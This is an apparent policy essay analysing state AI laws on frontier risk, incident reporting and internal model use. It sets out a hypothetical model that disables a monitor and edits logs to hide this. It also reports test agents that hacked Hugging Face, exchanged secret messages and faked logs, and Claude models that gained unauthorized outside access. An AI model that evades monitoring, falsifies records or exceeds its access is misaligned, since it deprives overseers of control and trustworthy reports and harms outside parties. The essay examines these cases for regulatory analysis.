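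Suppose that on February 1, 2028, a large developer starts using a new model to maintain its internal software, and no customer can use the model. The developer must explain in its framework how it manages the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. If it assesses the catastrophic risk from internal use, it must send California a summary, normally every three months. It doesn't have to publish a transparency report, because it hasn't released the model.

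On March 1 the model switches off a monitoring program that keeps interrupting its work, then edits the logs to hide what it did. Nobody knows, so no reporting deadline starts.

On April 20 an engineer notices that two copies of the same log disagree. If the event is reportable, the developer must tell New York and Illinois by April 23 and California by May 5. But the developer first has to decide whether the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". If it decides that the model was only trying to finish its work faster, it will file nothing. The states will then find out only if an employee reports the event, and California's frontier law protects few employees who do.

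If the developer does report, Arnold and Llerena say the laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. Officials can seek a penalty if the developer broke its framework, but the frontier laws don't let them order it to stop using the model. The public may eventually see an anonymized account. In California, officials must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute.

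Developers may take longer than seven weeks to discover an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during tests. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not identify it until August. Its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The company then searched about 481 million and found no other case as severe.

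In all four cases the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. These were failures of containment, and a company that was looking for such incidents took seven months to find one of them. A model that tried to hide its actions would presumably be harder to detect.

Hugging Face shut down the hack of its systems days before OpenAI, the developer, connected the intrusion to its own testing, according to the broadcaster KQED.

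Arnold and Llerena test the hack against each element of the deception category:

- Did the agents use deception against OpenAI? Perhaps. They got round its restrictions to steal the answers to a test, but in July nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide it.
- Did it happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior? Arguably yes. The evaluation was meant to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, not an attack on a real company.
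- Did it demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe? This is the hardest element to satisfy, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

Evidence on the first element came after California had concluded that no report was due. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their investigation. The agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local.

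That makes deception much easier to argue, though the element of catastrophic risk is still in doubt. The order of events supports Arnold and Llerena's main criticism. A developer must decide whether an incident was deceptive and how dangerous it was before it has to report it, but the report should help officials answer those questions.

### Did copying social media law cause the gap?

The argument that it did has three premises and a conclusion:

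1. States copied the frame of social media law into their AI laws.
2. Laws with that frame act on content that reaches people.
3. Frontier risks can arise without harmful content reaching people.
4. So state AI laws miss frontier risks.

Premise 1 is true of only some of the laws. The chatbot laws borrowed the most from social media law, and some laws on intimate deepfakes adopted its duty to remove content. Election deepfake laws draw mostly on election law, and the frontier laws on companies' own safety policies. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

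Premise 2 is mostly true, but the content laws no longer fit it completely. Minnesota's nudification ban applies to the tool as well as the image, and Adam's Law makes companies assess a chatbot before any child uses it. Some chatbot laws even address sycophancy, a form of misalignment, because users can see it in the replies. All of these laws still cover only risks that involve a person in a picture or a person in a conversation.

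Premise 3 needs rewording because in situation B harmful content does reach a person, the attacker. The attacker wants it and the eventual victims never see it, so a system that relies on complaints will not receive one. Situation C fits the premise as it stands. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges catastrophic harm less likely from customers' use than from internal use, at least for misalignment that is known or that appears only in certain contexts.

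The conclusion does not follow for state AI law as a whole, because three states have frontier laws that don't use the social media frame. It does follow for the content laws, but copying doesn't explain why. Election deepfake laws borrowed little from social media regulation, yet they miss situations B and C as completely as the chatbot laws do. A deepfake law written from scratch would still be about deepfakes. The content laws leave out frontier risk because legislatures chose other subjects before they chose a template.

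Defenders of the content laws can therefore reply that nobody meant these laws to deal with frontier risk, so it is unfair to blame them for missing it. This is a good defense of the laws, but it offers little reassurance about the states' overall position. By July 2026, 48 states had laws on intimate deepfakes and only three had full frontier laws.

The imbalance matters less than it appears from those numbers. A developer that changes its practices for California will probably use the same practices everywhere, so people in Texas benefit too. But Texas officials will not receive the incident reports. Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws limit what officials can share about companies' internal use of models, even though the federal government is usually better able to act on that information.

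Modelling AI laws on social media regulation causes harm when legislators mistake such a law for a general AI safety law. Adam's Law, for example, covers only risks to children, but its tests and audits make it look like frontier regulation. Court rulings on compelled speech in social media cases can also affect the frontier laws, regardless of what those laws borrowed from social media regulation.

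### General law and the case for waiting

Some people doubt that states need AI laws for any of these situations. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general laws on negligence, product liability, fraud and crime can handle new technologies, and that laws written for a particular technology usually do more harm than good.

Dickinson uses elevators as an example. When they were new, courts required only that builders and owners take reasonable care. Legislatures then added detailed rules, such as how strong the ropes had to be and who could operate an elevator. Minnesota required operators to have a license, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

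Dickinson applies the same reasoning to a chatbot that falsely accuses someone of a crime. A defamation claim requires that the defendant published a false statement and was at fault, but not that a human composed the words, so courts can apply defamation law to a chatbot's developer without a new statute.

Dickinson also argues that legislatures can't gather enough information about a fast-changing technology to write good rules, that large companies influence the rules they do write, and that agencies are slow to update them. The frontier laws give some support to the concern about company influence, because their central duty began as the companies' own policy.

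Under general law, the state can prosecute the attackers in situation B. Their victims could sue the developer for negligence, but they would have to show that it was careless and that its model's help made a difference, and the evidence would be in the developer's logs. The developer would answer that the attackers might have succeeded with a textbook, and that their crime was the real cause of the harm. If a pathogen killed many thousands of people, no company could pay for the harm, so the prospect of a lawsuit would deter developers less than it should.

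In situation C nobody has suffered an injury yet, so there is normally no claim for damages at all.

Dickinson concedes that fault is harder to find when a system is opaque. In one of the article's examples, a self-driving truck accelerates into a traffic jam because its neural network has mistaken stopped cars for scenery, and nobody can identify the decision that caused the error. Dickinson replies that the law can respond in several ways, including by leaving victims to bear some of the losses. That may be tolerable for a road accident, but it is much less so for a disaster on the scale that the frontier laws describe.

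California's suit against OpenAI is the best evidence for Dickinson's view. SB 53 did not require a report of the Hugging Face hack, according to state officials, but the attorney general could still sue under century-old legal doctrines such as public nuisance. The attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which is how lawyers argue negligence, and alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from its models during training and testing.

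The size of the penalty would depend on how a court counts violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law. If a court counted one violation for each of the 80 or so incidents in which OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents, the total would be about $200,000 per defendant. If it instead counted the number of people misled, for example, the total could be far larger. The court order that California wants is probably more important than the money, but no court has yet ruled on whether the state can get it.

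The suit also shows that general law can punish conduct only after it has come to light some other way. The attorney general could sue because Hugging Face and OpenAI had made the hack public. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the roughly 80 incidents. A reporting duty therefore fits Dickinson's view better than it may seem to, because it gives courts facts to work with without prescribing how to build a model.

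Other skeptics doubt the risk itself, or think states should not be the ones to regulate it. In 2024 eight members of Congress from California urged Newsom not to sign SB 1047, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical". When Mission Local asked them about the bill after the hack, Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna said it was better to regulate at the federal level.

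The hack shows that agents can escape a test and attack an unrelated company, the sort of event some critics had dismissed as science fiction. It does not show that a mass-casualty event is near. Hugging Face says the agents got into five customer datasets and affected no other models or datasets that customers use. Someone who wants to wait can also cite METR, which agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in July 2026.

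The disagreement depends largely on whether small incidents will come before large ones, and whether anyone will hear about them. If both are true, a state can reasonably wait and base its rules on experience. The Hugging Face hack was a small incident, and California learned of it from company announcements. Waiting is reasonable only with better reporting than the states have now, so even a skeptic has a reason to want the reporting rules fixed.

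### Gaps the frontier laws have of their own

Several gaps in situations B and C come from how legislators wrote the frontier laws, and would exist even if no state had regulated social media.

**Developers judge their own risks.** A developer decides which capabilities are dangerous, tests for them and decides whether its model has crossed a threshold. Others may disagree with its judgment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. State officials have no procedure for resolving such a dispute other than a lawsuit alleging that the company broke its framework.

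Arnold and Llerena point out that when a law requires companies to report their risk assessments but sets no minimum for those assessments, a company gains by assessing less often or less carefully. California's requirement that companies summarize their internal assessments has this weakness.

Outside review also depends on the developer. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. METR had much more access for a later study, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Mission Local reports that OpenAI restricted the Hugging Face investigators to 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities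 as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

These companies allowed more scrutiny than any state required of them, and even Illinois's audits will only check whether developers keep their own promises.

**No state can stop a developer from releasing a model.** According to a California Assembly analysis, an early draft of SB 53, unlike SB 1047, did not require developers to be able to shut a model down. If a developer's tests show that its model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the only thing in the three frontier laws that might prevent the release is the developer's own framework.

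A power to block releases has drawbacks. Officials would need enough expertise to use it well, and one state could hold up a model for the whole country. It also wouldn't help in situation C, where there is no release to block.

**Internal use gets the least attention.** This gap is growing as developers rely more on their own models. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, and an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes. Such a reviewer catches many human mistakes, but it could share a blind spot or an unintended aim with the model that wrote the code. For internal use, the frontier laws require a plan and sometimes a summary. They require the fuller transparency report only when the model is released, which may never happen. A developer whose strongest models fall below the compute threshold may have even fewer obligations.

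Arnold and Llerena propose changes that would address much of this. States would require developers to report stolen models and loss of control, even if nobody was hurt, and unexpected events that reveal advanced capabilities or security failures. Developers would also report regularly on models they have not released. Less urgent events could have longer deadlines, and if reporting quickly would interfere with handling an incident, developers could send a short notice first and the details later. Agencies would have the power to investigate and to change the list of incidents that must be reported.

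A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is sensible, since trivial reports could overwhelm officials. But the numbers so far are manageable, since Anthropic found four serious incidents in its search and OpenAI admitted to about 80 losses of control. Agencies are often slow to update their rules, as Dickinson would object, but changing the definitions now takes a new statute, which is usually even slower.

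Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Improving the list of incidents will not help much if nobody can tell whether companies are using it.

### Do content laws crowd out frontier laws?

Content laws could make frontier laws less likely by taking up legislators' time or by letting legislators say they have dealt with AI. They could also make frontier laws more likely by giving legislators, staff and enforcers practice with the same companies. No study has tested either idea, so the evidence has to come from the cases.

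California and New York both passed their first companion chatbot laws in 2025, and both legislatures passed frontier bills the same year. Illinois senators were considering many other bills on AI and related subjects in the session that produced SB 315. This record rules out a simple trade-off in which the states with the most content laws are slow to pass frontier laws. It does not show that content laws helped, because these are large Democratic states with professional legislatures, which would probably have passed more AI laws of every kind anyway.

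Elsewhere, there are signs that content rules and frontier rules compete for legislators' attention. In Tennessee and Nebraska, sponsors of combined bills dropped the frontier duties and kept the chatbot rules, though White House pressure explains much of that. In the clearest case of content rules displacing frontier rules on a legislature's calendar, Ted Cruz put child safety legislation ahead of a Senate committee session on AI. But this was one session, and he may have had other reasons for the delay.

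The evidence that content laws build capacity to regulate frontier AI is also thin. The committee that analyzed Adam's Law also held California's hearing on the Hugging Face hack, so some of the same legislators and staff learned about both subjects. The attorney general enforces both kinds of law. But in the best-documented case of borrowing, Adam's Law took audit language from a frontier bill, SB 1047. Auditors who learn to examine chatbots may later be able to examine frontier developers, but Illinois's audits of those developers begin a year before the first audits under Adam's Law are due.

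Much of the expertise gained from reading reports on suicide prevention doesn't help in judging whether a model can evade its monitors, and California sends the two kinds of report to different offices. Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments urgently build up regulators' capacity for frontier AI. If they are right, states will need to pay for frontier AI expertise directly.

Only three frontier laws are in force or on the way, so comparing whole states will not show for some time whether work on chatbot laws helps legislators regulate frontier AI or displaces that effort. Researchers could learn more by following individual legislators and committees over several sessions. If members who had worked on a chatbot law were later more likely to sponsor or vote for a separate frontier bill than similar members who had not, that would be evidence that the work built capacity. Evidence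 of crowding out would be those members dropping frontier bills they had previously supported.
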